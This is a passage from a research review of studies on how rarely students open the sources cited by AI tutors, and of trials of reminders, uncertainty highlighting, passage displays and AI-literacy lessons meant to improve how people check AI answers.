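The CRAAP test evaluates sources, but its criteria don't include whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. The encyclopedia article on the Great Reform Act would probably score well on all five criteria, even though it doesn't contain the claim that Grampound lost its seats in 1832. So the high scores in this study are compatible with the low rates of support that audits have found.

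Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 undergraduates to use nine chatbots, study the answers and judge their accuracy, without mentioning references to them. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. No chatbot exceeded 25% on either measure. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for Qwen, whose references were among the worst.

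The students had been asked to judge accuracy, so one would expect them to check more than during ordinary homework, yet they often agreed with an answer without looking at its references. However, the main text does not make clear whether the click rates are shares of references or of answers. If students clicked on 12% of ChatGPT's references, that would be about one click per answer, which is a fair amount of checking. If they clicked on a reference in 12% of answers, the rate would be close to Disdoc's.

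Ouyang and Narechania see a possible "trust gap" because students were highly satisfied but did little checking. This would be a problem if students were satisfied with wrong answers, but they do not report how many answers were wrong. One question was why leaves change color in the fall, which a good chatbot can answer reliably. Satisfaction also differs from trust, since a student may like a clear explanation without being sure it is true.

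The paper suggests that chatbots could adapt to their users, for example by giving students in-text references and experts concise answers. But all nine chatbots already included such references, and these students seldom used them. Placing the references better might help a little, but students also need a reason to open them.

### Why students leave links closed

In the abstract, Doney interprets the rare clicks as a sign that students were satisfied with the answers and previews. Later in the thesis, Doney also considers the possibility that students trusted the answers blindly. A designer can't tell from the click rate alone whether students were satisfied or had this blind trust, which is harmful.

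Some evidence suggests that previews made clicking unnecessary. In Disdoc's exit survey, which only 33 students answered, students rated the previews as more helpful for assignments than either the AI-written answers or the links, and most commonly said they never used the links. During the course, though, students reviewed 70% of the AI-written answers and only 28% of the posts containing the passages, which suggests that the answers got most of their attention. Ouyang and Narechania's students also hovered more than they clicked, perhaps because a preview was enough, but hovering was uncommon too. Previews probably explain some of the missing clicks, but not most.

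A more ordinary explanation may account for many more of Disdoc's unopened links. About a quarter of all its links led to a single file, the automatic tests for the web server project, and another 8% led to the project's instructions. Students working on the project probably had both open already. The links they did click led mostly to lecture slides, past exams and other documents they were less likely to have at hand. This explanation doesn't apply to chatbots that cite unfamiliar websites, so Disdoc's very low click rate may not generalize to them.

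Students' satisfaction with Disdoc's answers is hard to assess. They rated the answers' correctness at 1.40 on average, on a scale from −3 to 3. In the exit survey, 12 of the 19 students who answered the question said that Disdoc was occasionally wrong. Even so, most participants never opened a source.

These students may have had other ways to check the answers. A student whose web server still fails its tests after following Disdoc's advice will know that something is wrong. Four of the five tutors in the table served programming courses, where students can usually check answers this way. The history student has no such test for her date, so she needs sources more than a programmer does, but there is much less evidence about whether students like her open them.

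Effort is another likely reason students don't open sources. In *Exploring undercurrents of learning tensions in an LLM-enhanced landscape* (Divekar, Guerra and colleagues, 2025), 20 students at an American university had ten minutes to learn about each of two unfamiliar topics, how the internet works and how the power grid works, using ChatGPT for one and Google for the other. In interviews afterward, many said they liked ChatGPT because it gave them one continuous explanation and they didn't have to click through links.

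One student complained that Google had led them through three websites with different explanations, and said, "Just tell me one thing, right? Give me one process." This is a sensible request, since three pages written for different readers can confuse a beginner. The student wanted a simple account first and planned to research the topic further afterwards.

For students like this, a source link brings back some of the work they used the chatbot to avoid. It also takes them from an answer written for their question to a text written for someone else. Designers who want students to open links may do better to present them as the next thing to read than as a chore to complete before believing the answer. The students who used Disdoc to find past exams already treated links this way.

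The variety of sources that frustrated this student can also expose mistakes. If three websites give different dates for Grampound, a reader can see that something needs checking, whereas a single fluent answer hides the disagreement. Divekar and colleagues selected participants partly for their high self-rated expertise with AI tools, so other students may find search engines less frustrating or chatbots less convenient.

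Finally, students may skip the links because they trust the course's own materials. The comments about Alan and NeuroBot fit this explanation. With Disdoc, that trust would sometimes have been misplaced, because its collection accidentally included a previous semester's syllabus. Disdoc retrieved passages from that syllabus 88 times. A student who asked how the course calculated grades could have received an answer based on the old rules, with a link to a real course document. Opening the link would have helped only if she had noticed the date on the syllabus.

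These studies don't show which explanation matters most, and the balance probably differs between a course tutor and a general chatbot. None of them reports whether students click more often when an answer is wrong. If students do, a low overall click rate could be consistent with good judgment, since they would be checking mainly the answers that needed it. Doney's database recorded which reply each click came from and how students rated that reply's correctness, so it could support a rough comparison, though 112 clicks is a small sample.

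### Grades and course activity in a randomized trial

If students rarely open the sources behind a tutor's answers, the tutor might reduce their contact with course materials even when it draws on those materials. The best evidence on this comes from *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in fall 2025. The researchers grouped identical or similar courses and randomly chose which instructors' students would get a tutor. The tutor ran within the course website and used GPT-4o to answer from materials the instructor had selected.

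| Outcome, among sections of the same course | Effect of access to the tutor (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Final grades | −0.37 |
| Page views on the course site | −0.37 |
| Days active on the course site | −0.51 |
| Participation in online activities | −0.90 |

A fall of 0.37 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. The result is less certain when the comparison includes courses that were similar but not identical. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*, a conference version of the paper by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a fall in grades of 0.29 standard deviations across all courses, which was significant only by a looser standard than usual.

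It is unclear whether students in the trial saw citations. Liu and colleagues describe the tutor as retrieving from course materials, and the University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* adds that these included lecture recordings, but neither mentions source links. Descriptions of the university's other course chatbots suggest that links were possible. Maryland Today's *Got a UMD Question?* describes a study assistant that pinpointed where a topic came up in lecture videos. Carroll (2024), in *Your Favorite Prof—Backed by a Bot?*, reports that class chatbots could refer students to a specific chapter. Even if the trial's tutor could do the same, it may not have cited sources under every answer.

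The trial compared students who had access to a tutor with students who did not, so it can't show whether the tutor's citations made the results better or worse.

The fall in page views suggests that students spent less time on the course site, but page views are a rough measure of reading. They drop when a student asks the tutor for a deadline instead of opening the syllabus, even though the student loses nothing by doing so. And students who download all the readings in the first week may study them closely without opening the site again.

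The larger fall in participation is more worrying. Participation includes quizzes, discussion posts and submitted assignments, which a tutor that looks up information doesn't make unnecessary. Tutor users were also more likely than nonusers in the same classes to report asking their instructors fewer questions and sending them fewer messages. This comparison is not randomized, but it is consistent with students replacing some of their usual ways of learning with the tutor.

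According to the University of Maryland, however, the findings held even for students who had access to the tutor and did not use it. Reading the tutor's answers instead of the course materials can't explain these students' lower grades. Students who ignore an optional tool may be less engaged to begin with, which could explain part of this result. Instructors who had the tutor might also have run their courses differently, for example by setting fewer online activities. The trial included thousands of students but only 30 instructors, so chance differences between instructors could matter a good deal.

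The harm may also depend on the tutor and the students. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts the trial with another study by one of the trial's researchers. That study found tentative evidence that a little AI-supported math practice might help struggling middle schoolers.

The university now advises instructors to use the tutor as a supplement to course materials, office hours and work with other students. Source links could support this by sending students from an answer to the relevant slide or lecture. But about three-quarters of Disdoc's participants never clicked a link, so a larger share of students would need to click them for the links to have much effect.

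## Trials of warnings, uncertainty cues and teaching students to check

Mary McVee, a professor at the University at Buffalo, tells students to open the sources a chatbot cites and check whether they support its answer, according to *What students should check before trusting an AI answer* (2026). The advice is sound, but few students seem to follow it without prompting. Researchers have tried to get people to check more carefully by adding warnings, marking doubtful words, showing the evidence on screen and teaching students how AI goes wrong. Several of these measures led people to accept fewer wrong answers, but some did so only because people accepted fewer answers of every kind, including correct ones, as Learner B does.

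### Reminders to double-check

Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, tested a warning in a real course. In spring 2024, 199 students at a Canadian university completed a database assignment with access to a tutor built on GPT-4. They answered a hard question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help. For a randomly chosen group, the tutor's replies ended with a reminder, such as one to double-check the analysis for accuracy. The researchers also varied what students read beforehand: the tutor's full instructions, a short summary of its goals and limits, or an unrelated text.

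The tutor handled the question badly, and students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 after consulting it, yet their confidence rose by almost a full point on a 7-point scale. Students who saw the reminders lost 0.05 marks on average and the others lost 0.14, a difference just short of statistical significance. Students who saw reminders also wrote slightly longer messages to the tutor (an average of 26 words instead of 22), so the reminders probably added little time, if any. The text students read beforehand had no significant effect on their scores, but those who read the full instructions gained less confidence than those who read the unrelated text.

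The reminders may have helped students judge the tutor's advice or just made them more suspicious. The tutor was so unhelpful that a student who ignored it completely would have lost nothing. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed another question on which the tutor was usually right. The reminders had no significant effect on students' trust ratings.

Afterward, some students asked for citations to the textbook or other course material. One wanted a guarantee that the tutor, not the student, would take the blame for mistakes in exams and assignments. A student who thinks this way might welcome source links without opening them.

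Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave people both correct and incorrect advice. They asked 400 American adults to answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Some saw the plain advice. Others saw it with a reminder to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink, or with the final answer left out so they had to work it out from the reasoning. The figures below are for the logic questions and cover only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

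| Form of the advice | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice, and it added little time. This is surprising because the researchers had asked participants not to consult outside sources, so they could verify the advice only by thinking about it again. The improvement may also be due to chance, since the study made several comparisons. On the bean-counting task, the reminder made almost no difference. Discrimination was 21 points, compared with 19 for plain advice, when people were counted as relying on the AI if they moved more than halfway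 toward its estimate.

Highlighting mostly made people more suspicious. Suppose a student disagrees with a tutor 100 times and the tutor is right in 90 of those cases. At the rates in the table, highlighting would lead her to accept about 13 fewer right answers and about 2 fewer wrong ones. The drop in acceptance of right advice was not statistically significant, so the true drop could be much smaller. Leaving out the final answer looks better on the logic questions, but on the bean-counting task it nearly doubled the relative time people spent on the advice and reduced their ability to tell right advice from wrong to zero.

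Both papers warn that reminders may become less effective as people get used to them. In both experiments, people saw the reminders during a single short task. A student who sees the same sentence under hundreds of answers will probably stop reading it.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

An expression of doubt could do more than a standing reminder if it led people to open the source. Sohn, Hong and Park (2025), in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, tested this in a laboratory pilot. Participants saw a chatbot's answers to obscure trivia questions and decided whether to adopt each one. Half the answers were wrong, and some began with "I'm not sure". Every answer had a button that opened a source, which either supported the answer or was plainly unrelated to it.

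Participants opened the source 70% of the time when the chatbot expressed doubt and 30% of the time when it did not. After opening it, they adopted 58% of the answers with a matching source and 16% of those with an unrelated one. If students responded as strongly, adding a few words of doubt would encourage checking more than any arrangement of links described so far.

However, the pilot had only six participants. Sohn and colleagues also report that doubt lowered adoption more when the source was unrelated, but the difference was only two answers. Adoption fell from 36 to 30 answers out of 60 with unrelated sources, and from 38 to 34 with matching sources.

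The figures are also hard to reconcile. They imply that participants who didn't open the source adopted about 90% or more of the answers with unrelated sources, but only about 62% of the answers with matching sources. These participants should not have been able to tell whether a source matched, because they hadn't opened it.

Sohn and colleagues do not report adoption separately for right and wrong answers, so readers cannot calculate how well participants told the two apart. An answer can be right even when its source is unrelated, so participants who rejected nearly every answer with a bad source may have rejected many correct ones. The paper gives no figures for time.

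### Marking the doubtful parts

Highlighting worked much better in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) than it did on the logic questions. In the experiment, 120 Americans chose between pairs of cars with the help of an AI search tool built on GPT-3. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. On the last of three choices, the tool was likely to get a measurement wrong. One group saw plain text, a second saw the tool's less certain measurements in red, and a third also saw the more certain ones in green.

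| Display | Correct on the difficult choice |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 26% |
| Uncertain figures in red | 53% |
| Uncertain figures in red, others in green | 58% |

Accuracy on the two easy choices was about the same in all three groups, so people did not start rejecting everything. Those with highlighting also directed their extra effort quite well. Among those who began by asking the tool to compare the two cars, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question on the second choice, where the tool was reliable, and 15 of 31 did so on the third. The follow-up questions took some extra time. Ratings of the tool's reliability did not change significantly.

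The researchers had set up the trial so that the red marks would be useful. They gave the tool the correct measurements for everything except the first question about the last pair of cars, so the uncertain figures tended to appear where the tool was wrong, and asking again tended to produce the right ones. A real AI tutor may give a wrong answer with high confidence and repeat it, as GPT-5.1 did when it picked the same wrong option a hundred times. If the history student's tutor assigned a high probability to 1832, it would leave the wrong date unmarked or even color it green.

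Highlighting can also fail to convey what its designers intend. Li and Aral found that it lowered trust whether the model's confidence was high or low. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, confidence indicators did not make people significantly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. One of Warren's interviewees took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already double-checked, so she did not need to. Someone who reads the label this way is even less likely to click the link in a confident answer.

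A designer could test a tutor's uncertainty signals before students see them by counting how many of the tutor's known mistakes and how many of its correct statements they mark. If the signals marked mainly mistakes, it would be reasonable to hope for results similar to those with cars. Otherwise, the designer would do better to leave them out.

### Showing the passage instead of a link

A tutor can also show the relevant passage so that students don't have to click through to the source. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *To Believe or Not To Believe* by having 162 American adults check AI-written statements about three science news articles, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the statements were wrong. People could open either the whole article, the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, or an AI-written explanation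 of why the answer was right.

Irons and colleagues report how often people accepted an answer and how often they judged one correctly. Together with the 30% error rate, these two figures determine how often people accepted right answers:

share of right answers accepted = (acceptance rate + accuracy − 0.30) ÷ 1.40

The share of wrong answers accepted then follows from the overall acceptance rate. The results below are rounded.

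| Evidence | Seconds per correct judgment | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 | 91% | 26% | 65 points |
| Three passages | 33 | 84% | 19% | 65 points |
| AI explanation | 25 | 98% | 60% | 39 points |

People who saw passages told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who had the whole article, and took 13 seconds less per judgment, a reduction of more than a quarter. They were also somewhat more suspicious, accepting fewer right and wrong answers. Explanations made judgments faster still, but led people to accept most of the wrong answers. The explanations also raised trust in the AI that had written the answers. That same AI wrote the explanations, although participants had been told that a different AI would check the answers.

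The passages seemed to work best for simple facts, such as a location. When an answer summarized a finding or listed several threats to an animal, people who had the whole article were somewhat more accurate, though this difference could be due to chance. A three-paragraph passage may leave out part of the evidence, and readers who can't find that evidence seem to reject the answer. A tutor could show a passage when the answer is a date and send students to the full text when it is an argument.

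The experiment has two limits as a guide to tutoring. Irons and colleagues excluded data from people who hardly opened the evidence, so the results only show how passages help those who read them. Many of the wrong answers were also easy to refute. One placed a study in Alberta when the article said Scotland. A passage about the Great Reform Act that never mentions Grampound would not contradict the tutor's date so directly.

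More detailed evidence does not always change what people do. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 researchers used an interface that compared an AI's claims with the claims and evidence in the source papers. They trusted the AI's text less than when it had ordinary citations, but edited it in much the same way. They valued the idea of checking each claim, but time pressure, a slow system and a complicated display made this difficult.

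### Teaching students how AI goes wrong

Warnings and uncertainty cues work only in tools that have them, whereas students who learn to check answers can use that skill with other AI tutors. But a short lesson may make students more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school eight math puzzles with ChatGPT's suggested answers, half of which were wrong. Beforehand, a randomly chosen group spent about four minutes reading a text that explained how ChatGPT works, gave tips for using it and showed examples of hallucination. The others read only a short general introduction.

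Students who read the longer text accepted 63% of the right suggestions and 49% of the wrong ones, a gap of 14 points. The others accepted 81% and 56%, a gap of 25 points. With so few students, the lesson in the longer text may not have made their judgment worse, but there is no sign that it helped. The only significant difference was that students who read it rejected more of the right suggestions.

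Thinking for longer did not clearly help either. Students who took more time over wrong suggestions accepted fewer of them, but the same was true of right suggestions. The puzzles had no sources to open, and the students may have lacked a good way to use the extra time to judge the suggestions better.

A longer workshop had more encouraging results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French students aged about 13 to 15. Of these, 76 had attended a two-hour workshop on how language models fail and how to question them. Two days after the workshop, all the students solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these left out important information.

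| Behavior | With the workshop | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Used a well-written suggested question | 74% | 79% |
| Used a poor suggested question | 52% | 67% |
| Asked a follow-up after using a poor one | 59% | 28% |
| Average final score (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The students who attended mostly became warier where they had reason to be. Their judgments of whether the chatbot's answers were correct also matched the quality of the question more closely, which suggests that they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones and didn't just doubt more. The evidence that they could better tell good suggested questions from poor ones is weaker, since the groups did not differ significantly on the researchers' overall measure.

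Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed in scientific ability from the start. The workshop also did not cover checking facts against outside sources. The results show that two hours of practice can change how students question a chatbot, at least for a couple of days, but they give little evidence about whether students would open a link or understand what they found there.

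### Lateral reading

The best-known method for checking online sources is lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what other sources say about it and its claims. Someone reading "vertically" stays on the page and looks for signs of quality, such as a professional design or a long list of references. According to *Althea* (2026), which presents an AI tool for fact-checking, professional fact-checkers read laterally and do much better than novices.

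Teachers were using lateral reading before chatbots became popular. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, report on teaching it in a college civics course and warn that students who lack fact-checking skills may accept information at face value. Mah, in *How do I fact-check AI search results?*, applies it to AI answers in a 60-minute lesson for schools. Laflen (2026), in *Traditional Information Literacy Instruction Prepares Students to Evaluate AI Texts*, argues that existing instruction of this kind carries over to AI.

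It should carry over, but students need to be clear about what they are checking. If the history student investigates the encyclopedia her tutor cited, she will learn that it is reputable and may feel reassured about the date. But the problem is in the tutor's answer, so she needs to look beyond it and search for "Grampound" herself.

The first experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues gives some idea of how an independent search affects accuracy and time, though it did not teach lateral reading. Ninety people chose between cars using either an AI search tool or an ordinary search engine. On a choice where the AI tended to be wrong, 93% of those using ordinary search chose correctly, compared with 47% of those using the AI. On the easier choices the two groups were about equally accurate. People took about 3.4 minutes per choice with ordinary search and 1.6 with the AI.

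Suppose a tutor is wrong on 10 of 100 questions and these figures apply. Searching independently for every answer would take about three extra hours and prevent four or five mistakes, which is roughly 40 minutes for each one. Few students would do this for homework, and it would usually be a poor use of their time. Searching only for the few facts an essay depends on makes more sense, and good uncertainty signals would help students choose which facts to check.

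### When opening a source does not help

Students who open several sources may still not know how to judge them. Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025) review 64 controlled experiments on teaching people to judge the credibility of sources in *Judging a text by its author*, and note that the skill often requires explicit instruction. Besides lateral reading, the lessons covered historical thinking, sourcing (paying attention to where a text comes from) and multiple-document literacy (comparing and combining several texts). All of this may take beginners more effort than experts, because beginners are learning the subject at the same time.

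Suppose the history student finds three pages. An encyclopedia describes the Great Reform Act of 1832, a travel site says that Grampound lost its seats that year, and a page on Cornish history says 1821. A historian would notice that only the last page discusses Grampound's case in detail, and would wonder whether the travel site's date was the same guess as the tutor's. A beginner who had done everything McVee advises and more might still count the first two pages as support for 1832 and become more confident in the wrong date.

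This helps explain why people in Kim's experiment were often still wrong after opening a link, and why passages on the right topic misled even physicians. Showing the passage on screen makes the words easier to find, but the reader still has to judge what those words prove.

Some checks require very little expertise, however. The student can search the cited page for "Grampound" in a few seconds without knowing anything about parliamentary reform. If the word isn't there, the link does not settle the question. Teachers could start with checks like this and leave the harder comparison of sources for later.

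Students will need to keep practicing what they learn, since *Althea* cites evidence that the effects of information literacy teaching fade without reinforcement. It also describes a study in which conversations with an AI helped people judge news more accurately at the time, but their unaided accuracy had fallen significantly four weeks later. Only 67 of the 105 people recruited finished that study, but it is still a reason to be careful with tutors that do the checking for students, since students may become more accurate with the tool while their own skill declines.

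A course can give students regular practice in checking AI output by making it part of the assignment. *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human-GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned students to one of three ways of using AI in repeated class activities. One group had to evaluate the AI's output against course materials and justify what they used. Another had to work out their own approach before consulting the AI, and the third could use it freely. All the students did the same tasks, so the design can separate the effect of checking from the effect of thinking first. Required checks take up class time, but they don't depend on hurried students choosing to click source links. A useful follow-up would give the same students a mix of right and wrong answers a few weeks after the requirement ended, and record which ones they accepted and whether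 they still opened the sources.
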